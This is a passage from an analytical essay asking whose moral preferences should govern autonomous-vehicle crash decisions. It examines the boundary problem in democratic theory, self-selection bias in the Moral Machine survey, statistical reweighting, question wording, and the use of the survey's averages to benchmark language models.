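It seems doubtful that parents' votes can represent all children well in crash decisions, because they might represent child passengers better than child pedestrians. Parents care most about their own children, who may be in the back seat, while a child on the crossing usually belongs to somebody else. In the third survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, people rated sacrificing the car's passengers to save pedestrians as less moral when they imagined riding with a family member than when they imagined riding alone.

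An alternative is to appoint someone to vote on their behalf. In a paper in Bowman's collection *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022), Arrhenius proposed "guardian angels" who would vote in the interests of people not yet born. The same device could work for small children, but someone would have to choose the guardians, and the guardians would have to decide whether to treat a child mainly as a passenger or as a pedestrian. It may be simpler to follow Valentini's distinction by giving children no vote but requiring whoever sets the policy to consider their safety.

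Visitors from abroad could answer a survey, but they are not on any list of residents. A rival to the all-affected principle, the *all-subjected principle*, gives a say to everyone whom a law binds. This includes tourists, who have to obey local traffic law. Arrhenius argues that on a natural reading it includes everyone on Earth, because anyone who went to South Africa and broke its laws could be prosecuted there. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest resolving such difficulties by treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected principle.

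Arrhenius also allows for adjusting people's influence to the probability that a decision will affect them. A tourist who spends one week a year in the invented town might then count for 1/52 of a resident with similar habits, and 5,200 such tourists would count as much as 100 residents.

Whelan objected that the all-affected principle would require a different group of voters for every decision. This objection is much weaker for a survey, because an analyst can use the same answers to calculate the result for riders, residents or any mixture of the two, provided that enough people from each group have answered. The makeup of the Moral Machine's sample is a separate problem.

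### Citizens of the place where the cars drive

Most governments would probably use the electoral roll to decide whose preferences count. The roll already exists, and the people on it can vote out a government whose policy they dislike. The same government writes the traffic laws and decides whether the cars may operate, so it can act on voters' preferences and be held accountable for the result.

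The usual objection is that borders leave out affected people. Arrhenius gives the example of Barsebäck, a Swedish nuclear plant just across the water from Copenhagen. Swedes controlled the decision to build it through their parliament, but Danes, who had hardly any democratic influence, would arguably have suffered most from a serious accident.

When Stockholm held a referendum on charging drivers to enter the city, only the city's residents could vote. The Institute for Futures Studies notes in *Who Decides who Gets to Decide?* that the people most affected may have lived just outside the city. An autonomous taxi service could raise the same problem with commuters, and a list of citizens would also leave out long-term foreign residents.

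In Bowman's collection, the philosopher Robert Goodin asks why electorates follow geography. The best reason he finds is that people who live near one another interact more often, more deeply and more predictably. Nearness was a convenient proxy for being affected, but Goodin argues that globalisation has made it a poor one and that voting rights should therefore now extend beyond state borders.

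His conclusion applies less to crash decisions than to most other policies. A car can only hit someone who is close to it, wherever its programmers are. The cars' energy use affects people elsewhere, as Baum points out, but the choice between two groups at a crossing does not. A local list of voters should therefore match the affected population fairly closely, as long as "local" means the area where the cars operate. A national list might be worse, because it would let millions of people who never visit the city outvote those who walk there every day.

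### Stakeholders named in advance

Designers can consult a small group chosen for its connection to the decision instead of a whole population. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) did this for a service that transports donated food. An algorithm matched donations with recipients and had to balance efficiency against fair distribution. Each participant helped build a computer model of their own views, which then voted on their behalf.

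The voters had a stake in the service whose policy they were setting, unlike visitors to a public website. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and taking part in the design made the procedure fairer.

This approach has advantages over an open website. The participants know the service and live with its decisions. If the designers publish which groups they consulted, outsiders can also see who is missing and complain.

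A more theoretical argument also favors choosing informed people. Some philosophers value democracy because it tends to produce correct decisions. Arrhenius, who does not hold this view, observes that if this is democracy's purpose, the right to take part should depend on how likely someone is to get the answer right, not on the all-affected principle. Applying this argument to crash decisions would also require agreement on what a correct answer is, and people consult the public partly because they lack that agreement.

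A taxi company would find it hard to copy the food service, because a food charity deals with its donors and volunteers regularly, while a taxi company has no relationship with the people who will cross in front of its cars. It could invite organisations of cyclists, parents or blind people to speak for them, but the company would be choosing which organisations to invite, and their officials may not share their members' views.

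Consultation can also be narrow. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) analysed 80 research papers that called their approach participatory and reported interviews with 12 of their authors. Most of the projects asked stakeholders about particular settings and did not let them make the main design decisions. A panel on autonomous vehicles could similarly be asked to adjust the weight on passengers' lives after the company had decided to rank victims by age.

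### All of humanity, by person or by country

Consulting everyone avoids having to justify counting only the preferences of people within a particular border. It also suits a manufacturer that wants to use the same software everywhere, and it gives a pedestrian's opinion the same weight whatever her nationality. Some researchers add that a large crowd may judge better than any one of its members, because individual moral mistakes cancel out in the average.

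Baum questions this last argument. Claiming that the crowd's judgments are better requires a standard for what counts as better, and taking that standard from the crowd would be circular. A designer who already has such a standard could program it into the car directly.

The all-affected principle also gives little support to a worldwide poll on local crash decisions. Someone in Lagos who never travels to Osaka has almost no stake in how cars behave there, so a principle that matches influence to stakes gives her almost no influence. Counting her equally would mean treating her as a source of moral insight rather than as someone with an interest to protect.

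A worldwide policy could be decided by counting individuals or countries, and the two methods can give opposite results. In a hypothetical world of three countries, the largest has 80 million people, 60% of whom want passengers given priority. The other two have 10 million people each, and 40% want this in each. Counting individuals gives 48 + 4 + 4 = 56 million in favour out of 100 million, a majority. If each country casts one vote according to its own majority, the proposal loses two to one.

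Baum notes that this kind of reversal happened in the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2016, when one candidate won the popular vote but another won the electoral college, where votes are cast by state. The US Senate goes further by giving every state two seats regardless of population, which the framers of the constitution did to protect small states.

Equal votes for countries, as in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, would protect small countries in the same way. But one resident of Luxembourg would then have about as much influence as 2,000 residents of China. Counting individuals avoids this inequality but could let a few very large countries determine how cars behave everywhere else. A better argument for using countries as units is that they make traffic law, and a manufacturer needs each government's permission in any case. But governments with that power can also set their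 own rules, and then nobody has to weigh one country's preferences against another's.

Miller's *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* argues that three things should be settled together: where and to whom decisions apply, who takes part in them, and which issues they cover. In a worldwide poll on a city's crash rule, people everywhere vote on a rule that applies only in that city. This mismatch disappears if the city's road users set the rule, or if a worldwide poll covers only rules that will apply worldwide.

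One of the Moral Machine's creators suggests a division of this kind in Behavioral Scientist's *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*, with a universal code of general principles and each country working out the difficult details for itself. He admits that even this could be hard. When German experts drafted a national code for autonomous vehicles, they could not settle how to weigh the driver's life against the lives of uninvolved people. The riders and walkers of the invented town disagree on the same question, and a country that took it on would still have to choose whose answers to count.

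## Who answered online, and how do they differ from the people the cars affect?

A government that decides to represent its residents still has to find out what they think. The Moral Machine's answers all come from people who found its website and chose to play, and those people may not think like everyone else.

### From the public to the dataset

A resident's opinion could get lost at any of six stages on its way into the data.

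| Stage | Who is missing afterwards |
|---|---|
| Having internet access | People who are offline |
| Reading one of the site's languages | At first, everyone who read no English; from March 2017, everyone who read none of ten languages |
| Hearing about the site | People whose friends, feeds and newspapers never mentioned it |
| Choosing to play | People who were busy, uninterested or put off by the idea |
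| Finishing a session | People who left before the thirteenth dilemma |
| Taking the optional survey | People who played but gave no personal details |

The site could only record people who arrived, so nobody knows how many it lost at the first four stages. Only about 21% of respondents (492,921 people) completed the last stage, the survey, partly because the site did not offer it in its first four months. The worldwide averages use everyone's decisions, including those from unfinished sessions, but all the information about age, gender and education comes from that 21%.

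These losses can bias the results if the people who drop out would have answered differently from those who stay, which seems likely for anyone who dislikes the exercise itself. A visitor who finds it repugnant to choose between an executive and a homeless person may close the page. Her view that a car should ignore social status is then missing from the data, and counting more people of her age and gender may not restore it.

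### Mostly young men who went to college

About 70% of the people who filled in the survey were men and 28% were women. Most had been to college, and most were in their twenties or thirties, so the strong preference for sparing the young comes mostly from fairly young people. Awad and colleagues compared the US respondents with 15 million records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2012 to 2016. The respondents were younger than the country as a whole and more often male.

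The sample's demographic imbalance may matter less than it seems, because different kinds of respondents gave similar answers. In regressions that included age, gender, education, income, politics and religion together, every effect was below 0.1 on the probability scale. If men and women differ by less than 0.1, cutting the men's share from 70% to 50% moves the average by less than 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. None of the six characteristics divided respondents into groups with opposite preferences.

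This last result is less reassuring for age, because "older" meant the oldest quarter of respondents between 15 and 75. The sample was so young that this quarter probably begins well before retirement age.

The team also checked whether survey-takers chose differently from players in general. The effects had the same direction and similar sizes in both groups, so survey-takers seem to be fairly typical players, though the check cannot show whether players are typical of the public.

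### What reweighting can correct

The standard correction is *post-stratification*, which reweights a sample so that its demographic groups have the same shares as in the target population. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, give the usual formula for each respondent's weight:

weight = (group's share of the population) / (group's share of the sample)

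In an invented example, 60% of young people and 40% of old people support some crash rule. Young people make up 80% of the website's sample but only 40% of the population.

| | Calculation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Sample as it stands | 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% | 56% |
| After reweighting | 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% | 48% |

Each young respondent now counts 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 times and each old one 0.6/0.2 = 3 times, which turns the majority into a minority. Weighting also reduces precision. When the weights average 1, a common formula estimates the effective sample size by dividing the actual size by 1 plus the variance of the weights. The variance here is 1, so 1,000 weighted answers are about as precise as 500 equally weighted ones.

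Awad and colleagues reweighted their US respondents to match census data. They divided people into 300 cells using six age bands, two genders, five income bands and five levels of education. They dropped the 20 cells that had no respondents, which held less than 4% of the people in the census data. After reweighting, every effect except the preference for pedestrians over passengers kept its direction and rank. The five strongest effects barely changed.

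That exception was one of the two weakest effects, so a change there is not surprising. But it concerns the conflict between passengers and pedestrians, where the choice of target population matters most. An official could cite this check to support a rule about numbers of lives, but not one that ranks people inside the car against people outside it.

Post-stratification also assumes that the people in a cell who took the test resemble those in the same cell who didn't. The team calls this a strong assumption and notes that someone would have to repeat the analysis for the other 129 countries in its comparison.

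In the invented example, the assumption fails if the older visitors are unusually keen on technology and their views differ from those of older people in general. Suppose 50% of all older people support the rule, compared with 40% of the older visitors. True support is then 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 50% = 54%. The raw figure of 56% was 2 points too high, but the "corrected" figure of 48% is 6 points too low and wrongly puts support below half.

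Eckman and colleagues simulated reweighting under much more favorable conditions. They imagined a population divided equally between people who are quick to call a tweet offensive and people who are slow to do so. They deleted half the quick group's labels, then copied that group's remaining labels to restore the balance. Language models trained on the repaired labels were about as good at estimating how many people would object to a tweet as models trained on the balanced set. Results were mixed for hate speech, which was rarer. But the researchers deleted labels at random, so the remaining ones were typical of their group. The Moral Machine's visitors were not selected at random, so they may not represent the people who didn't visit.

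### Why a slight bias matters in a large country

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that answered, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population. ρ is the correlation across the whole population between answering and holding the opinion. It is zero if supporters and opponents are equally likely to answer.

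To prove the formula, let R be 1 for people who answered and 0 for everyone else, and let G be a person's opinion. The sample average is the population mean of R × G divided by the mean of R, which is f. Subtracting the population mean of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. That covariance equals ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, because √(f(1 − f)) is the standard deviation of R. Dividing by f gives the formula. The proof requires no assumption about how people came to answer, but it does assume that their recorded answers are their real opinions, which is doubtful for forced choices.

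For another invented example, take a country of 250 million adults who are evenly divided on some rule, so σ is 0.5. The website has 448,125 volunteers there, as many as in the largest national sample in the Moral Machine comparison. The fraction f is 0.0018 and the square root is 23.6. With a correlation of only 0.005,

error = 0.005 × 23.6 × 0.5 = 0.059

or about 6 percentage points. A random sample of about 72 people would typically be that far off. The usual 95% margin for 448,125 answers would be 0.15 points, about 40 times too small.

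In this country, a correlation of only 0.005 means that about 20 in every 10,000 supporters visited the site, compared with 16 in every 10,000 opponents. That difference makes the result wrong by about 6 points, and the error would be the same if ten times as many people had visited in the same proportions.

Meng estimated the correlation of 0.005 from the 2016 US presidential election, when Donald Trump's supporters were slightly less likely than other people to report their preference in a large survey. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would have been only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. The Moral Machine also had about 2.3 million respondents.

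Nobody has measured ρ for the Moral Machine, since that would require knowing the public's true answers. But we can calculate how strong the selection would have to be to produce a given result from an evenly divided public. If we treat each choice as one person's vote, 74.5% of respondents worldwide spared the younger group. To get this from an even split, people who favour the young would have to be 0.745/0.255 = 2.9 times as likely to play as people who favour the old, which seems unlikely. Respondents chose to stay on course only 53% of the time, so people who favour that option would only have to be 13% more likely to play than people who favour swerving.

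Self-selection probably didn't reverse the strongest preferences, but it could have produced the weakest ones. The voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues uses the size of each preference as well as its direction, so an error of a few points could change some of its decisions.

### Vaccine surveys with a known answer

In 2021 researchers had a rare chance to measure this kind of bias, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted how many adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine while three online surveys asked people whether they had. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the surveys with the official count.

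| Survey | Answers | How it reached people | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | Invitations to Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 per wave | Texts and emails to sampled households | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 per wave | A panel recruited by post, with tablets and internet access for people who had none | 4.2 points |

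The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its margins of error contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's estimate of the April vaccination rate was no more accurate than an estimate from fewer than 10 randomly chosen people.

Weighting explains only part of the difference. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and its share of people without a college degree was nearly 20 percentage points too low. But the Household Pulse weighted by both education and race, and in late May its estimate was still more than ten points too high. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos survey by age and gender alone, roughly as the Facebook survey did. This made the estimate 1 point worse, but it was still only 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey. Most of the Axios-Ipsos survey's advantage must have come from how it recruited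 its panel.

Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys in the same analysis also missed the official figure. In India, too, the larger of two surveys gave the less accurate vaccination rate, according to *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023).

A reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), accepts that the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination. It objects that Meng's correlation leaves out sources of error other than biased sampling and is of little use for judging how well a survey tracks trends. The point about trends is reasonable for a survey designed for comparisons over time, although Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. But it has little bearing on crash decisions, where a policymaker wants to know what the public thinks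 now.

The Moral Machine took fewer precautions than any of these surveys, since it didn't invite people at random and its team tried demographic weighting only on Americans. But vaccination may be more closely tied to answering a health survey than moral views are to visiting a website. The 17-point error is therefore a reason for caution, not an estimate of the Moral Machine's own error.

### The other defences of the sample

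Awad and colleagues suggest that their respondents resemble likely early adopters, though they concede this is hard to verify. Only 28% of the respondents were women, so if the suggestion is right, women would also make up only about 28% of early adopters.

The strength of this defence depends on the target population. It has some force if the policy should represent buyers or riders, but a taxi company can now survey its own passengers instead of guessing who they will be. It fails if the policy should represent everyone who uses the roads, because pedestrians include children, very old people and people with no interest in technology. It fails for a country's citizens for similar reasons. It helps little if the target is a panel of informed stakeholders, since someone can be enthusiastic about driverless cars and know nothing about the junctions where they will operate. If the target is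 all of humanity, an online survey leaves out everyone who is offline.

The team also argues that its sample is less biased than those in most psychology and economics experiments, which may well be true. A less biased sample helps a psychologist learn whether an effect exists outside the laboratory, but a regulator needs to know how strong the preference is among the residents of a particular place.

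A better argument is that countries' answers correlate with independent measures of their cultures and economies, which random clicking could not produce. These correlations would not, however, reveal a bias shared by visitors in every country. If visitors everywhere favoured the young by 10 points more than their compatriots do, the order of the countries and all the correlations would stay the same, but every national figure would be 10 points too high. Something close to this happened in May 2021, when the Facebook vaccine survey ranked the US states much as the CDC did, with a rank correlation of 0.78, but overestimated their vaccination rates by 16 points or more on average.

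Finally, the team points out that testing nine attributes on representative samples in hundreds of countries would be close to impossible. This is hard to dispute for a worldwide study, but a single government has an easier job because it needs a sample from only one country and can leave out attributes it would never use, such as social status.

### Surveys designed to represent the public

A study in Sweden shows that this is feasible. Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024), in *Should it stay, or swerve?*, collected 12,815 choices from a representative sample of 1,317 people. In their scenario, a rock falls in front of a driverless car, which can either hit the rock and kill its passengers or swerve and kill the pedestrians in the other lane. Each group had up to five people. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions and used the answers to estimate how many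 passengers outweighed one pedestrian.

| Pedestrians | Choices that spared the pedestrians | Passengers needed to outweigh one pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Adults crossing legally | 78% | about 4 |
| Adults jaywalking | 61% | about 2 |
| Children crossing legally | 89% | about 6 |

The directions agree with the Moral Machine. Swedes also favoured pedestrians over passengers, gave extra protection to children and gave less to jaywalkers.

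The effect sizes are harder to compare. In the Swedish scenario, sparing the pedestrians always meant driving straight on, so the 78% combines a preference for pedestrians with a reluctance to swerve. The Moral Machine varied the two separately and found weak effects for both. The much stronger Swedish result could be due to the sample, the country or the story about the rock, and the study cannot separate these.

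The second-strongest preference in the Moral Machine was for saving more lives. Most Swedish choices also saved the larger group, but only 20% of respondents did so every time they could. A car that always minimised deaths would therefore match most of the choices, but go against most respondents' answers in at least one situation.

Habla and colleagues also review older surveys about saving lives that did not involve driverless cars. Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2008) asked people to choose between road-safety projects and found that they valued younger lives above older ones, and pedestrians above drivers of the same age. Cropper and colleagues (1994) found that the median respondent would give up more 60-year-olds to save a 30-year-old than to save a 20-year-old or a 40-year-old, so "spare the younger" may be only a rough description of what people want.

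*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) seems to contradict the Moral Machine. Bigman and Gray surveyed 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in the United Kingdom, in samples that roughly matched each population. When respondents could say that a car should treat children and elderly people equally, about 80% did. But both the question and the sample differed from the Moral Machine's, so this result can't show how much self-selection contributed to the difference. In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues countered with slider answers from 585,531 users of the Moral Machine website, which still showed a strong preference for the young. Those answers came from the same self-selected visitors, so they can help test the effect of the question's wording but not of the sample's makeup.

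Neither the Swedish survey nor Bigman and Gray's gave the Moral Machine's own dilemmas to a random sample of the public. Doing so would be the cleanest test, and a sample from one country would not need to be large. In the hypothetical country of 250 million adults, a perfectly random sample of 1,000 would be more accurate than the 448,125 volunteers unless the correlation between playing and opinion were below about 0.0013. Real samples are never perfectly random, because some people refuse to take part.

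### Filling the gaps with a model

Officials who have only the volunteers' data can do better than simple reweighting. The 300 cells that worked for the United States would be useless in a country with 101 respondents, the smallest national sample in the team's comparison, because most cells would be empty. *Multilevel regression with post-stratification* handles the empty cells in three steps.

First, an analyst fits a regression that predicts people's answers from characteristics such as age, gender, education and region. "Multilevel" means that the model pulls estimates for regions with few respondents, for example, towards the general pattern, much as Kim and colleagues treated individuals within a group. Second, the model estimates an answer for every cell, including those with no respondents. Third, the analyst averages these estimates, weighting each cell by its census population.

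Suppose that only five women over 65 in some region played, and that all five favoured a rule. Simple reweighting would put support in this cell at 100%. If the regression predicts 70% and its prediction carries as much weight as 20 respondents, the estimate becomes

(5 × 100% + 20 × 70%) / 25 = 76%

With 500 such women, all in favour, it would be 99%.

The method solves the problem of thin data, but it still assumes that visitors resemble non-visitors with the same characteristics. To relax this assumption, the analyst needs a characteristic that predicts both who plays and what they answer. Interest in technology is an obvious candidate, but censuses don't measure it. A survey of a small random sample could measure it and include a few of the dilemmas, which would show how much the volunteers' answers differ from everyone else's.

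Bradley and colleagues list related approaches that combine surveys of different quality or use a known error on one question to correct others. They consider it an open question whether a small, careful survey, analyzed with methods that borrow information across groups, would do better than a large, biased one.

### The average as a standard for language models

The worldwide average that Takemoto uses as a standard for language models has had none of these corrections. Each model answered up to 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas, and its score is the distance between its nine average marginal component effects (AMCEs) and the human ones:

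D = √(sum over the nine attributes of (model's AMCE − human AMCE)²)

On average, the distance was about 21% smaller for a model ten times larger. Takemoto describes this as better alignment with human moral preferences and recommends larger models, or models that reason at length, where moral failures would have serious consequences.

But D measures distance from the website's visitors, not from the public. Suppose each of the nine averages differs from the public's true value by 0.12, equivalent to a 6-point error in the share of choices. A model that agreed perfectly with the public would then score √(9 × 0.12²) = 0.36, while one that copied the visitors would score 0, so choosing the model with the lower D would mean choosing the one that matches the public less well. Larger models may also approach the visitors' average partly because the people who write most of the internet's text resemble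 those visitors, though Takemoto's data can't be used to test this.

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models predict human answers, using the Moral Machine as one of 20 datasets. Its approach is more careful because the prompt describes the group whose answers the model has to predict. A model can therefore do well by predicting what visitors to a website chose, whether or not those visitors resemble anyone else. The best of 45 models scored 40.80 out of 100, where 0 is no better than treating all answers as equally likely. Only 8 of the 20 datasets used representative sampling, and the researchers acknowledge that the collection does not represent any single population. But they describe the part of the test that covers all 20 datasets as measuring how well models simulate "broad and diverse human populations".

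## Do the answers record norms that people hold?

Even a random sample in which everyone replied could not make up for a badly designed question. If a government asked its residents only whether a car should kill a man or a woman, it would find a preference about gender even in a country where almost everyone thinks gender should not matter.

### Adding a third answer

Bigman and Gray suspected that the Moral Machine had this problem. In their main survey, they randomly divided American and British respondents into two groups. The first group (1,129 people) answered a simplified version of the Moral Machine, choosing for each of eight attributes which of two kinds of people a car should kill to save the other. The second group (1,223 people) answered the same questions with a third option, which for age was to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally".

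The answers of the group with two options closely matched the website's worldwide results, but the group with three options mostly chose equal treatment. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. Equal treatment was the most common answer to seven of the eight questions, and the exception was whether to save more people or fewer.

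Participants were randomly assigned to see the third option, so the difference between the groups must come from how the question was asked. Self-selection is probably not why the Moral Machine recorded preferences about gender or social status, because a roughly representative sample had preferences in the same direction as the website's volunteers when given a similar forced choice between two options.

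The 87.7% also shows how a forced question can inflate a weak preference. Gender had one of the weakest effects of the nine attributes in the Moral Machine, where respondents weighed it against the others. When two people differ only in gender and respondents must choose between them, even a slight preference can decide the answer.

In a second survey, of 843 Americans, the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the attribute. Large majorities still chose this option for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who obey the law.

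A third survey asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One considered only the structure of the situation, such as how many people were on each side. The other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the first car. But the question bundled the personal features together, so a respondent who wanted cars to protect children had to accept a car that also favoured executives. The result therefore can't show that 89.9% of respondents want cars to ignore age.

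### The missing word

Awad and colleagues replied that the wording had pushed people towards equality. In the main survey, the first two options contained the word "kill", but the third did not. They suggested that the third option could equally be described as a car that would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive. The second survey's version of this option mentioned killing, and on half of the questions the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the main survey.

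Some of that drop may come from differences between the samples rather than the wording. The main survey used samples that roughly matched the American and British populations, while the second recruited people on Mechanical Turk whose average age was 35. To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers would have to assign the two versions at random within one sample.

The reply also pointed out that visitors to the Moral Machine who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it. The two outcomes in every dilemma differed in at least one other way, such as which group would die if the car stayed on course. If millions of people had ignored age, its average effect would have been close to zero.

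If everyone answered equally often, at most 51% of the website's visitors could have ignored age. Someone who ignores age spares the younger group about half the time and contributes 0 to the AMCE, while someone who always spares the young contributes 1, so an average of 0.49 requires at least 49% of visitors to have favoured the young. Yet about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to ignore age. The two samples may differ, but the forced-choice version of the survey gave results like the website's. It seems more likely that many people who want cars to ignore age still consider it when they have to choose between a child and a grandmother.

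### What the sliders added

The 585,531 sets of slider answers that Awad and colleagues cited in their reply came from a page that visitors could open after their 13 dilemmas. The page had nine sliders, one for each attribute. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors could put it in the middle to value both equally. The midpoint had no label, so no loaded word could sway visitors toward or away from it. More than 99% of the visitors who saw the page moved at least one slider.

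The table compares the three methods on the eight attributes that all of them covered.

| Attribute | Moral Machine choices favoured | Most common answer with an equality option | Most common slider answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | More people | More people | More people |
| Age | The young | Equality | The young |
| Law | People crossing legally | Equality, then the law-abiding in the second survey | People crossing legally |
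| Social status | High status | Equality | Equality |
| Fitness | The fit | Equality | Equality |
| Gender | Women | Equality | Equality |
| Relation to the vehicle | Pedestrians | Equality | Equality |
| Intervention | Staying on course | Equality | Equality |

The sliders also confirmed the preference for humans over pets, which Bigman and Gray did not ask about.

The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both found that people want cars to save more lives, and that most don't want cars to rank victims by gender, fitness or status. The slider answers on status contradict the choices in the website's dilemmas, where visitors clearly favoured executives over homeless people. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas revealed an implicit bias, and that the same visitors would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it.

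The real disagreement is over age and, to a lesser extent, the law. The slider answers support Awad and colleagues here, but they may have stayed close to visitors' earlier answers because each slider started at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, which the website had calculated from the choices that person had just made. The researchers found the same pattern when they counted only the people who had moved a given slider, but the starting position may still have influenced how far those people moved it.

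### What should a car do with "equally"?

*Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) argues that people who choose the option to treat two people equally want impartiality, meaning that the car should ignore the victims' personal characteristics. This does not tell the car which way to steer, so it needs another rule.

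In one example, a car is about to hit a child and its mother. If it swerves left, only the child dies, and if it swerves right, only the mother dies. A car that always stays on course would kill both. A car that chose at random among the three manoeuvres would kill both a third of the time. A car that saved as many lives as possible would swerve but still need a way to choose the direction. All three cars ignore age, but they produce very different results.

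Paulo and colleagues asked 102 people about nine dilemmas in which the impartial option was a specific rule and openly mentioned the killing. Participants chose the impartial option 76% of the time when the rule was to stay on course, 67% when it was to choose randomly, and 61% when it was to alternate between the two kinds of victim. Across the three rules, 90% of answers were impartial about gender and 74% about status, but only 41% were impartial about age, with the other 59% sparing the child.

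Support for ignoring age was 77.3% in Bigman and Gray's main survey and 61.1% in their second, but it was a minority view in the last survey. The samples and wording differed, and the last sample was small, but the fall fits the suggestion that "treat equally" attracts some people who dislike what it would mean in practice.

Forced choices can also hide disagreement about saving the larger number. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, asked 389 Americans about an empty car that had to kill either one pedestrian or two. Most (67.6%) wanted it to kill one, but 30.6% wanted it to choose at random, with equal chances. On the Moral Machine, those who wanted a random choice would have had to pick one of the groups, and their answers would have been indistinguishable from those of people who preferred that group.

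People might choose a random draw in a hypothetical case only to avoid responsibility. To check this, Bodenschatz and colleagues gave German students a real choice between cancelling one person's earnings, cancelling those of two others, and leaving it to chance. The earnings averaged about €8.70 per person. Of the 50 students whose decision counted, 46% chose the random draw, compared with 34.6% of 52 students who decided hypothetically. Random choice remained common when the stakes were real, though the groups are too small to show that real stakes make it more popular. Of 72 other students who rated the possible decisions, half considered the random draw the most moral.

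### Certain deaths and small risks

A real car, unlike the one on the Moral Machine, may not be sure whether a figure is a child or a small adult, whether a collision would be fatal, or whether a swerve would work. An article in The Conversation (2018) pointed out that preferences between certain deaths are then not enough. Suppose one manoeuvre has a 10% chance of killing a child and another has a 50% chance of killing a pensioner. If the car weighs each death by its probability, it should endanger the pensioner only if the child's life counts for more than five times as much:

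0.10 × value of the child's life > 0.50 × value of the pensioner's life

The website's respondents spared the younger group in about three quarters of cases. They could have done this whether they valued a child's life slightly more than a pensioner's or ten times more.

People may also use different principles when the outcome is uncertain. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with 1,638 participants. The probability of a collision strongly affected participants' judgments when they knew it, but less so when they didn't. Many seemed to regard staying in the lane and braking hard as a reasonable default, even where swerving would have caused less expected harm. After an accident, participants also judged this default more consistently, while their opinion of swerving depended more on the outcome. On the Moral Machine, the preference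 for staying on course was very weak and braking was never an option, so its results barely reflect a rule that people might want for most real emergencies.

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, put participants in the driver's place. Their car could hit a wall and endanger them, or continue and endanger five pedestrians. In the first experiment, with 94 participants, the driver and the pedestrians always faced the same risk of serious injury, which ranged from 10% to 90%. Hitting the wall would therefore always cause a fifth as many injuries on average. Someone who only wanted to minimise injuries would choose the wall every time, but participants became less willing to do so as the risk rose.

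In a second experiment, 276 people were shown different risks for themselves and the pedestrians. They chose to hit the wall more often when the pedestrians' risk was high and their own was low. A third experiment asked 111 people how great the pedestrians' risk had to be before the car should hit the wall. The average threshold rose with the driver's own risk but always stayed below it. These people seem to have been weighing the two risks against each other, and a survey in which death is certain records only their answers at the extreme end of the range of risk.

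Ordinary driving involves much smaller risks. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) surveyed 1,807 people in Germany, matched to the population by age, gender and region. Each participant saw a self-driving car between two other vehicles and could move it sideways in 99 small steps. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. Driving exactly in the middle minimised the chance of any collision.

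On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it. This agrees with the Moral Machine's preference for saving more lives, but the adjustments were small: with five people on one side and one on the other, the car ended up about a tenth of the range from the middle. Participants made similar adjustments when they imagined sitting in the car themselves, although leaving the middle increased their own risk, which almost all participants in a follow-up understood. Earlier surveys, in which death was certain, found that people wanted their own car to protect them, so willingness to take risks for others may depend on the size of those risks. People may also be more generous towards strangers in a drawing than they would be in traffic.

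### Judging a case and choosing a rule

Each click on the Moral Machine decides one imaginary crash, whereas a car's policy applies to every crash of that kind. Bigman and Gray illustrate the difference with race, which the website left out. If it had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, their combined answers might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. The slider results for social status are a real example of this difference.

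However, a general question does not always get closer to what people believe. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021), in *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?*, compared ratings of specific decisions with answers to a general question. Participants first rated 15 crash decisions from one to five stars. Some participants were told that a human had made the decisions, and others that an artificial intelligence had. The ratings showed no bias against the machine. But when participants said how far they agreed with a general statement that machines should be allowed to make such decisions, they were more negative about machines than about human drivers.

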